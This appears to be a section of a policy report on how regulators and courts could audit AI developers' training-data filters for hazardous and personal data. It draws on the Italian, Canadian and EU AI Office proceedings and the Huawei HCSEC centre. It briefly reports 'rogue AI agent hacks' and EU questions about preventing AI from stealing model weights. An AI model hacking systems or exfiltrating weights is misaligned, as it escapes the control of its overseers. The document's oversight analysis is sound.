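Sworn testimony would be just as useful to an auditor. Before designing any searches, an auditor could ask the developer for a signed list of its search tools and the searches it has already run for hazardous material. A false answer would carry a penalty if a law or contract provided for one.

A judge can also overrule a developer that refuses a search, which nobody could do in the OpenMined trial. But the process is slow. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences over access to training data and chat logs. Companies release new models much faster than the court resolves these disputes, so a safety audit would need a referee with technical knowledge who could settle them in days.

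### Known articles and unlisted hazards

The publishers' search was easier than a safety auditor's would be, because they own the articles and could give OpenAI the titles, web addresses and full texts. A program can search the training data for an article's n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A 1,000-word article contains 981 overlapping runs of 20 words. Changing ten words alters at most 200 of them, so at least 781 still match, and any one of those is enough to find the article. False matches are rare, because two writers seldom produce the same 20 words by chance.

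This method fails for hazardous knowledge, which can appear in wording that no auditor has a copy of. A forum post may explain a laboratory technique clearly without repeating any 20-word sequence from the paper that introduced it. To find the post, an auditor would have to search by meaning, which is prone to the same errors as the classifiers in *Deep Ignorance* and the one-word queries in the OpenMined trial.

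Exact matching would still be useful for part of an audit. An auditor could list papers that any reasonable filter should remove and search for them in the filtered corpus. If several turned up, the filter had missed them or had never run on their source. Finding none would show much less, because the same methods might still appear in different words. The auditor would also have to keep the list secret from the developer, whereas the publishers could load their texts onto OpenAI's machine without much harm.

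The publishers could also miss one article in ten and still have millions to show the court, but for a safety auditor, the documents a search misses matter as much as the ones it finds.

Even a perfect search covers only data that still exists and that the developer provides. OpenAI deleted two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, around mid-2022, before any of these suits. Ryder (2024), an OpenAI researcher, declared that the company used two book collections to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but, to his knowledge, no later GPT model. The authors' experts can't inspect the deleted collections, so the court has to rely on statements like his and any surviving records. A developer that expected audits would have to keep its filtered corpus, or at least a fingerprint and a detailed log of it, for as long as the model was in use.

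Courts also act only after someone with a legal grievance has sued. The Times could sue over articles it owns, but nobody has a similar claim over the knowledge of how to grow a pathogen. Customers or investors might be able to sue over a false claim about filtering, but probably after the model's release. If the developer had published the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, people would already have downloaded them, and a court could not recover every copy.

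## Data protection investigations of AI training data

Data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law, can open investigations on their own initiative, unlike courts. AI training concerns them because web text contains a lot of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Authorities in Italy, Canada and Ireland have each investigated an AI developer's use of such data. The Italian and Canadian authorities worked mainly from OpenAI's documents and answers, and neither ran its own search of the pretraining corpus.

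### Powers over confidential data

In the European Union, data protection authorities get their powers from Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Britain kept much of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 sets out the powers of the Information Commissioner. The table compares the two sets of powers, and its last column lists how each power could help someone auditing a training-data filter.

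| Power | GDPR, Article 58 | UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Possible use in a filter audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Order to supply any information the authority needs | Information notice, which a court can enforce | Obtain thresholds, test results and job logs |
| Audit | Data protection audit | Audit by consent, or by assessment notice | Check records against the developer's account |
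| Enter and inspect | Access to premises and equipment, under national procedure, and to all personal data the authority needs | Assessment notice, or a judge's warrant | Search the corpus where it is stored |
| Stop processing | Temporary or permanent limit, including a ban | Enforcement notice | Halt training until the developer fixes the filter |
| Delete data | Erasure order | Enforcement notice | Remove documents from the corpus |

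The assessment notice is the British power most like an audit. It can require a company to let the Commissioner's staff enter its premises and watch it process data, help them view data on its equipment, explain what they find and make employees available for interview. The Act doesn't expressly let the staff run their own programs on the company's machines, which they would need to do to search a training corpus. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to make a company arrange a report by an approved expert. Such a report may be more useful for a filter audit, since a privacy regulator is unlikely to employ many people who have filtered a large corpus.

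The Commissioner also audits companies that agree to be audited. In November 2024 the office reported on its voluntary audits of firms that make AI recruitment tools, in which it made almost 300 recommendations. A developer that knew its filter was poor could decline a voluntary audit, and the Commissioner would then have to decide whether to issue a notice.

The GDPR also binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy during and after their employment. In Britain, staff who disclose confidential business information without lawful authority commit a crime. Developers therefore have less reason to fear leaks from a regulator than from an auditor bound only by contract. Regulators also have powers of entry, but they can't easily use them on servers in another country.

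### The Italian block and fine

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

OpenAI offered corrective measures and asked the Garante to lift the block, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante agreed to suspend the block on nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, give people ways to object and to correct errors, check users' ages and run an information campaign. None of the conditions required OpenAI to show the Garante its training data or change its filters. By 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions with the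 earliest deadline.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes two written requests for information sent to OpenAI during the investigation, in April and October 2023. OpenAI answered that more than 99 percent of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that the rest was licensed or produced by OpenAI. It said it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data, filtered out hate speech, adult content and spam, and used a Microsoft service to remove personal information during fine-tuning.

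The Garante asked whether OpenAI used techniques such as entity detection, in which software picks out names, places and dates, to find personal data in text. OpenAI referred it to an earlier answer about its safeguards at each stage of training. The Garante left part of that answer out of the published decision, at the point where OpenAI discusses filtering after pretraining, so readers can't tell how fully OpenAI answered the question.

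The Garante's inquiry into whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully depended more on when OpenAI documented its legal basis than on how it described its filters. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the intrusion on people's privacy, and must be able to prove that it has one. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, but the assessment it gave the Garante was undated. The first draft of a related document was dated 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's release. The Garante alleged that OpenAI couldn't show it had identified a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI replied that the GDPR hadn't applied to it until people in the EU started using ChatGPT.

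In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign (Garante, 2024). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the main findings included the lack of an adequate legal basis for training. Chiara's *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (2025) lists other breaches, including failures of transparency and accuracy and a failure to report the March bug. The Garante could decide the question of legal basis from the dates on documents, so its answer did not depend on how well OpenAI's filter worked.

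OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Court of Rome (2026) heard the case on 18 March. The court, which had suspended the decision a year earlier, annulled it, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It ruled only on jurisdiction and didn't consider whether OpenAI had committed the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. The GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when the bug occurred but, by its own account, formally set up an Irish subsidiary within days of discovering the bug.

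Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga also stress that the court never examined OpenAI's compliance, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The annulment therefore does not reflect the quality of the Garante's evidence, but it shows that an investigation can take years and then fail because the wrong authority conducted it. A law on filter audits would need to specify which authority is responsible for each developer, including a developer that opens an office in another country partway through an audit.

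The power to stop processing works much faster. The Garante used it again at the start of 2025, when it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). A national block pressures a company to answer questions, but it leaves the trained model in use elsewhere.

### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presents their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI had retired by the time of publication.

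The commissioners collected written answers from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed several employees and tested ChatGPT as ordinary users over about six months. They also asked to examine OpenAI's systems. OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations. It also didn't confirm the exact size of its datasets, saying only that they contained trillions of words. The commissioners wrote that without access they couldn't directly assess how well OpenAI's filtering worked.

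OpenAI told the commissioners that for both models it had removed duplicate text and certain kinds of website, including adult sites and sites with pirated content. For GPT-4 it said it had also removed sites that exist to compile information about people, such as checkpeople.com. It had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children, and the commissioners thought discussion forums were probably in the data too.

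The commissioners concluded from these answers that the datasets "necessarily included" sensitive information, such as medical details and information about children. The inference is sound, because a large collection of social media posts will contain some people's medical problems, and an authority can know this without reading the posts. It can establish that sensitive data is present by showing that the developer did little to remove it. The commissioners next faced the harder problem of establishing whether little sensitive data remains after better filtering, which takes more than reading a description of the filter.

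### OpenAI's masking tool

After seeing the commissioners' preliminary findings, OpenAI told them it had developed a tool to mask personal information in its pretraining data and users' conversations. The tool looks for details such as names and phone numbers, and uses context to tell private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. For example, it can leave a politician's office number in the text while masking their home number. OpenAI said it had used the tool throughout the training of the models that now power ChatGPT.

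OpenAI supplied results from two of its own tests. In the first, the tool had a recall of 98 to 99 percent and a false positive rate of 3 to 6 percent on a public benchmark of about 300,000 synthetic text samples. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the tool on a small part of that benchmark, so the test samples resembled text it had been trained on. In the second, OpenAI compared the tool's decisions with those of professional annotators on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts and reported substantial agreement.

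Neither test shows how the tool performs on a web crawl. Forum posts and scanned records contain misspelled names, nicknames and details that identify someone only in combination. Chen and colleagues' experiment with filtering for weapons-relevant text suggests that good results on synthetic documents can be misleading. Even if the benchmark result held for a web crawl, masking would leave 10 to 20 million personal identifiers in a corpus that started with a billion.

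OpenAI also reported that the tool detected 25 percent more identifiers than the third-party tool it replaced. Even if the new tool detected every identifier, the old one would have missed a fifth of them. OpenAI had used the old tool to clean the conversations on which it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An outside tester could have found the weakness with a modest set of labelled conversations, without access to the pretraining corpus.

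The federal commissioner accepted that the new tool, combined with OpenAI's other measures, could significantly reduce the amount of private information in future training data. He based this conclusion on "OpenAI's representations and our understanding". On the four claims that a filter auditor could test, the commissioners had OpenAI's own test results on the filter's design and its statement that the filter ran on the data behind the current models. They had no measurement of what remained after filtering.

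The investigators could have asked for more evidence even without access to the systems. OpenAI told them it still keeps the unfiltered data. It could have run the filtering tool on a random sample of those pages, and annotators bound by confidentiality could have counted the identifiers the tool missed.

A search might also have helped. The commissioners could have chosen some phone numbers and asked OpenAI to count their occurrences before and after masking. OpenAI said that its training data has no index, and that looking someone up takes specially built software and a lot of computing power. But when a person with a common name asks about their data, OpenAI will say whether the name appears in its training datasets, so it can search for specific text, although slowly. The commissioners would still have had to trust OpenAI to run the search honestly and on the right data.

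The four commissioners reached different conclusions under their respective laws. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, treated the case as conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the personal data it had scraped from the web and could not obtain that consent. Quebec's commissioner considered the problems with consent and retention unresolved.

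OpenAI disagreed with the findings but promised a blog post for Canadians, clearer notices to users and better responses to people who ask for their data. It will also send the commissioners quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it has kept these promises. The commitments don't include an outside test of the masking tool, and OpenAI didn't agree to the commissioners' recommendation that it stop collecting social media and forum posts.

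### The Irish inquiry into Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, an AI chatbot. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data collected from those posts between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X made the commitment permanent in September, and the court case ended.

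In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. Its announcement set out the legal questions but did not describe a search of the training corpus. In March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum described the Italian decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe, which implies that the Irish inquiry was still unfinished. The Irish inquiry therefore offers no precedent yet for how a regulator should examine training data.

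The X case would be a good one for trying a direct search, however, because X has the posts, their dates and the accounts that wrote them. Inspectors could select posts by European users from the disputed months and search the corpus for runs of the same words, as the publishers did with their articles in OpenAI's data. Finding many of the posts in a corpus that X had prepared after its promise would be strong evidence that it had broken the promise, though finding none would be less conclusive.

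### Orders to delete data and models

Unlawful training data is harder to deal with once a model has been trained on it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that an authority may order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate.

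American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement with the photo app Everalbum that required it to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Someone could therefore be prosecuted for lying, but the commission still had to rely on the company's statement. A large language model costs far more to replace than a photo app's models, so a regulator would find it much harder to justify deleting one over a small share of its data.

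The Canadian commissioners recommended a less drastic remedy. OpenAI should "untrain" its models so that they no longer used Canadians' personal data collected without consent, or show why this was impossible. OpenAI replied that current methods can't do it. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can trace and remove the effect of one document. When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI instead blocks the person's verified details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training.

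Blocking a model's answers may be enough to protect a home address, but it is much weaker protection when the model has learned to help with weapons. A determined user may get around the block, and anyone who obtains the weights can remove it. A regulator that discovered a serious gap in a weapons filter after training might therefore have to either tolerate the model or order the developer to retrain it.

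### Using privacy law as a model for filter audits

Under the GDPR, a company has to prove that it complied, so missing records count against it. The Garante didn't need to discover when OpenAI had first considered a legal basis, because OpenAI had to show when it had done so. A law on filter claims could place the same burden on developers, which would help auditors a good deal. A developer that said it had filtered its whole corpus but couldn't produce a log for every source would be in breach, even if the auditor never found an unfiltered document.

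Even with good records, the auditor would not know how much hazardous text the filter had missed. A privacy authority can often decide a case without knowing how much personal data a filter missed, because it is judging whether the company had a legal basis, informed people and respected their rights. An audit for weapons-relevant text mainly needs to establish how much remains and how dangerous it is. Privacy authorities would also have little reason to investigate such text, since a method for growing a pathogen is not personal data. The EU's AI Act, unlike the GDPR, addresses risks of that kind.

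Privacy law can hinder a filter audit. OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners that it keeps raw web data to repeat training runs, examine what influenced a model and improve its filters. The commissioners were concerned that old collections of personal data attract hackers and include pages since taken down. The federal commissioner accepted a locked archive for future, lawfully collected datasets, under strict conditions. Quebec's regulator recommended that OpenAI anonymise or destroy the personal information once it had served its purpose, unless OpenAI specifically told users that it was keeping the information as a historical reference.

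An auditor of a weapons filter would want the developer to keep the raw data, because comparing it with the filtered corpus is the most direct way to see what the filter removed. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to mask people's names in both versions and keep the masked copies for the audit, since an auditor looking for pathogen research rarely needs those names. The masking would have to leave scientific terms unchanged, including the names of the many bacteria, such as *Salmonella*, that are named after people.

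## The EU AI Office's power to demand training-data information

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* notes. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

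The AI Office can demand information about a training corpus and its filter, and probably the filter code as well. The AI Act doesn't clearly give it a right to search the corpus itself.

### Records that developers must keep

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires a developer to keep technical documentation of its model, including the training process, and to give it to the AI Office on request. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents, which for training data include the type and provenance of the data, the "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering etc)", the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the measures to detect unsuitable sources. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a later copy, has almost the same wording.

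Under Annex XI, a developer that filters its corpus has to describe the filter to the AI Office. But the annex doesn't mention thresholds, recall or an estimate of what the filter missed, so a few general paragraphs might satisfy it. The Commission could add requirements for error rates and document counts for each source without reopening the whole Act. Article 53 lets it amend the annex through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object.

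Developers don't have to keep this documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence if they publish the weights and some technical information. The exception doesn't cover "models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose developers have extra duties under Article 55. OpenAI's gpt-oss models may well qualify for the exception. If they do, the AI Office has no Annex XI description of their CBRN filter to request, and outsiders have only the one sentence in the model card.

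Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) object in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* that the documentation relies on trust, because nobody has technically verified that the filter worked as described. This is a fair criticism of Article 53 on its own, so the Commission has to use its other powers to check the documentation.

### The public summary

Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, including for open-source models. The template for this summary has three sections, covering general information about the model and its data, the data sources, and how the developer processed the data. According to the European Commission, developers must name large public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, though smaller companies can list fewer. Developers give the amount of data only in broad ranges, to protect trade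 secrets.

The summary is meant mainly for people with legal rights at stake, such as copyright holders. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* (2025) says it should be comprehensive "instead of technically detailed". The template's general section covers the data "after pre-processing and before the training", so it doesn't show what a filter removed. Developers must explain how they removed illegal content, but a paper on making a virus more transmissible may be legal to publish, so a developer could fill in the whole template without mentioning a filter that removes such papers.

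The table compares the summary with what the Commission can obtain in confidence. The last column is an interpretation of what the Commission could justify asking for.

| Question about the filter | Public summary | Annex XI documentation | Further information under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sources did the developer use? | Large public datasets, most-scraped domains, descriptions of the rest | Type and provenance of the data, and how the developer selected it | Complete list of sources |
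| How did the filter work? | Removal of illegal content | Curation methods, including filtering | Word list, threshold and test results |
| Did it run on all the data? | Not covered | Not expressly covered | Job logs with document counts for each source |
| How much hazardous text remains? | Not covered | Not expressly covered | Results of a search that the developer runs |
| Did the developer train the released model on the filtered data? | Not covered | Not expressly covered | Records linking the dataset to the training run |

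WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the Commission "will not perform content-level audits", though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. The wording is the law firm's and probably reflects recital 108 of the Act, which says the AI Office should check the copyright policy and the public summary without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. The recital doesn't mention hazardous content, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating binding rules, so it would be a weak argument against searching training data for weapons-relevant biology.

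### Requests for information and model evaluations

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request a developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

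A request for training-data information has to relate to a duty under the Act, but no article requires a developer to filter its training data. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission can easily connect a question about filtering to Article 55, which requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice on compliance lists filtering of training data as one possible safeguard. If a developer relies on its filter to reduce biological risk, the Commission needs to know how well the filter works. For a smaller model, the Commission could ask about filtering only to check the Annex XI documentation.

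If the answers to an information request aren't sufficient, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

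The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to cover the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". AI & Partners, a business association, had objected to similar wording in the March draft because the standard would differ from one developer to another, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Commission kept the phrase, but the final regulation also requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

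The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. In the OpenMined workflow, every new query showed the data owner what the evaluator was looking for. With logging off, an evaluator appointed by the Commission could test a model on a secret list of hazardous topics without revealing the list to the developer.

### Access to the filter code and the corpus

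The Commission has a good case for obtaining filter code. Article 92 mentions source code, and an evaluator can't judge a filter's design without reading its code. A developer could reply that the article covers only the model's code, and that the filter ran before the model existed. The Commission could then request the code under Article 91, as additional information it needs to assess compliance.

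The Commission's case for searching the corpus is weaker, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions training data. The Commission could point out that the regulation's list of access types is open-ended and that some of a developer's employees can read the corpus. The regulation also requires a developer to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are needed for the evaluation. But both the list and this clause describe access to a model, and the corpus is the material the developer used to make it.

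Article 74 of the Act also supports the narrower reading. As adopted in 2024, it expressly gives national authorities access to the training datasets of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Lawmakers did not give the Commission the same right over general-purpose models.

Commentators also don't claim that the powers extend to the data. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes Article 91 as a power over documentation and Article 92 as a power over the model and its source code. The law firm CMS lists APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure in its summary of the draft regulation. Kyrychenko and colleagues, who write about copyright, think the AI Office could open a forensic investigation and check whether a developer had applied its filter, but only after someone reports an infringement. Article 91 doesn't contain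 that condition, so the Commission could ask for job logs at any time if it needed them to assess compliance.

Most likely, the Commission can obtain everything written about a corpus and probably the filter code, but a developer that refused to let it search the corpus directly would have a reasonable argument in court. No court has ruled on this yet.

The Commission could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the developer to run a search and report the counts. The counts would be information, which Article 91 plainly covers, and a false answer could lead to a fine. This would resemble the OpenMined trial with a legal penalty added, but it would have the same technical weakness, since the Commission couldn't tell from the counts whether the developer had searched the right dataset.

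The Commission also cannot inspect a developer's premises when it investigates a general-purpose model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 75a allows such inspections only for AI systems within the AI Office's exclusive competence. These include systems that a company builds on its own model, which would seem to cover ChatGPT. Officials inspecting ChatGPT might therefore enter the building where OpenAI keeps its training records, but they would have to show that the records were relevant to ChatGPT.

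### Confidentiality and the choice of experts

Article 78 requires everyone who receives confidential information under the Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. Under the Code of Practice's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office will request only the items from the standard documentation form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. Recipients must also have effective cybersecurity. Article 78 requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, so anyone who wanted to repeat a check years later would probably depend on the developer's own copy.

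The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts, and the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against METR and Apollo Research, whose embedded assessors have recent agreements with the companies they would evaluate. Few other outsiders have as much experience inside AI companies. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

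The public may learn very little from an investigation, because neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires the Commission to publish its findings. If the Commission examined a filter and found nothing wrong, customers and other governments might never learn of the examination. METR, by contrast, can publish its assessment of Anthropic without the company's approval.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

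The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and formal powers are available if these aren't enough.

The Commission used its formal powers within a month of their taking effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had sent its first requests that week. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, including how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models.

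A second set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Many earlier summaries had been sketchy, according to Euractiv.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv reported them on the 26th. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Those questions could have covered filtering, but no published description mentions it.

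It isn't entirely clear what happens to a company that ignores such a letter. Euractiv reports that the Commission could fine the company only after sending a second request, but Article 101 doesn't mention a second request, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. The title may have caused the confusion, because under the separate rules for AI systems a company has no duty to answer a "simple" request.

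By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the replies covered safety and security, whereas Euractiv had linked that number to the copyright letters. Later that month, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. These requests may be the August letters, since Virkkunen described their subjects in nearly the same words. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all.

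As of early December, no Article 92 evaluations or fines were publicly known. Christoph points out that the Commission's first proceedings against large platforms under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines in their first year, and that the AI Office has fewer staff. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office expand its team for general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030.

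### A hypothetical request about a biology filter

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion releases a model with systemic risk and says it removed weapons-relevant biology from the training data. One of its engineers then reports through the AI Office's whistleblower tool that a batch of licensed journals was not filtered. In the first informal talks, the developer says the filter was applied to all the data.

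The Commission sends a request under Article 91, citing Articles 53 and 55 as its legal basis and stating that it wants to check how the developer reduces biological risk. It asks for a list of sources, the number of documents from each that entered and left the filter, and any tests of the filter's recall. The wording matters because a developer asked to "describe" its filtering could answer the question with a general account.

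The developer sends its test results but gives only one total for all sources, so nobody can tell whether the journals got through the filter. The Commission could already seek a fine for an incomplete answer. It could also start an evaluation under Article 92 and appoint a biologist and a data engineer to examine the filter code and the weights. They could run the fine-tuning test suggested by *Deep Ignorance*, which uses harmless text to bring out knowledge the model was supposed never to have learned. If the developer refused to let them search the corpus, the Commission could defend its reading of Article 92 in court or send another Article 91 request for the counts for each source.

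If the logs show that the journals never passed through the filter, the developer hasn't necessarily broken the Act. It could argue that its other safeguards reduced the biological risk enough, and the Commission would need expert evidence to prove otherwise. But if the developer had repeated in its formal reply that the filter covered everything, the Commission would have a much simpler case, because it would only have to compare the reply with the logs. The Garante was in a similar position when it relied on the dates of OpenAI's documents.

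Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the draft, and may submit up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly all of the Commission's evidence under confidentiality terms. The Commission must normally impose a fine within five years of the infringement. Each new request restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

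The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, that is €600 million. For failures to supply information or access, Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million, which would be €200 million here. But Article 101 applies the same maximum to a misleading answer, a refusal of access and a breach of the developer's main duties. The lower figures match those Mondaq gives for AI systems under Article 99. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

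A fine wouldn't remove the knowledge from the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage to health or safety. The missing journals might justify that if they contained detailed methods for growing dangerous pathogens, which someone would first have to confirm by reading them.

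## The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The AI Office can appoint outside experts for one evaluation at a time. Britain has used a permanent team to examine the code of one company, Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment British phone and broadband operators used widely. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but government officials made the final decisions about what it examined.

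HCSEC's engineers found hundreds of faults in Huawei's products, but for most of the centre's first decade they couldn't show that the source code they were reading was the code that ran in British networks.

### Direction, staffing and independence checks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed HCSEC's work. Each year NCSC, HCSEC and the operators agreed which products to examine, and an NCSC technical director approved the plan. GCHQ also led the appointment of HCSEC's senior managers, and all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

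HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). They produced 30 reports that year, of which 24 covered single products, 5 covered an operator's whole installation and 1 covered software quality. The pandemic had reduced their time in the secure building, the only place where they could do their core work. In 2019, before the pandemic, they evaluated 42 products. The NCSC wanted them to look at every relevant product at least once every two years. Huawei's products were too large and complex to analyse by reading alone, so the engineers built tools that scanned everything.

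When HCSEC found a fault, it told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases it could withhold the details of a nationally important vulnerability from Huawei until Britain had dealt with the risk. It did this in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, supervised HCSEC and reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, HCSEC, government departments and the operators. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could decide.

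Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked whether HCSEC could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Its auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and mostly found small problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact faults before the NCSC or the operators did, and HCSEC changed its software to prevent a repeat. Huawei was also persistently late in delivering what HCSEC asked for. It had 12 weeks to supply hardware and 30 days to supply source code, and in 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests.

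The NCSC, not Ernst & Young, judged the quality of HCSEC's technical work, even though it approved the centre's plans and its parent agency had helped to choose the centre's managers. It called HCSEC's expertise world-class every year from 2018 to 2021. The number of faults HCSEC found suggests this was fair, but the annual reports mention no outside check on the NCSC's opinion.

### Source code that didn't match the networks

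Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. HCSEC had Huawei's source code, while British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If the two didn't match, even a perfect review of the source code would reveal little about the networks.

Binary equivalence is proof that the software in use is what the inspected source code produces. To establish it, HCSEC had to build a product in Banbury from the source code and compare the result with the version Huawei sold. The two files could differ only in ways Huawei could easily explain, such as a harmless date stamp that changes with every build.

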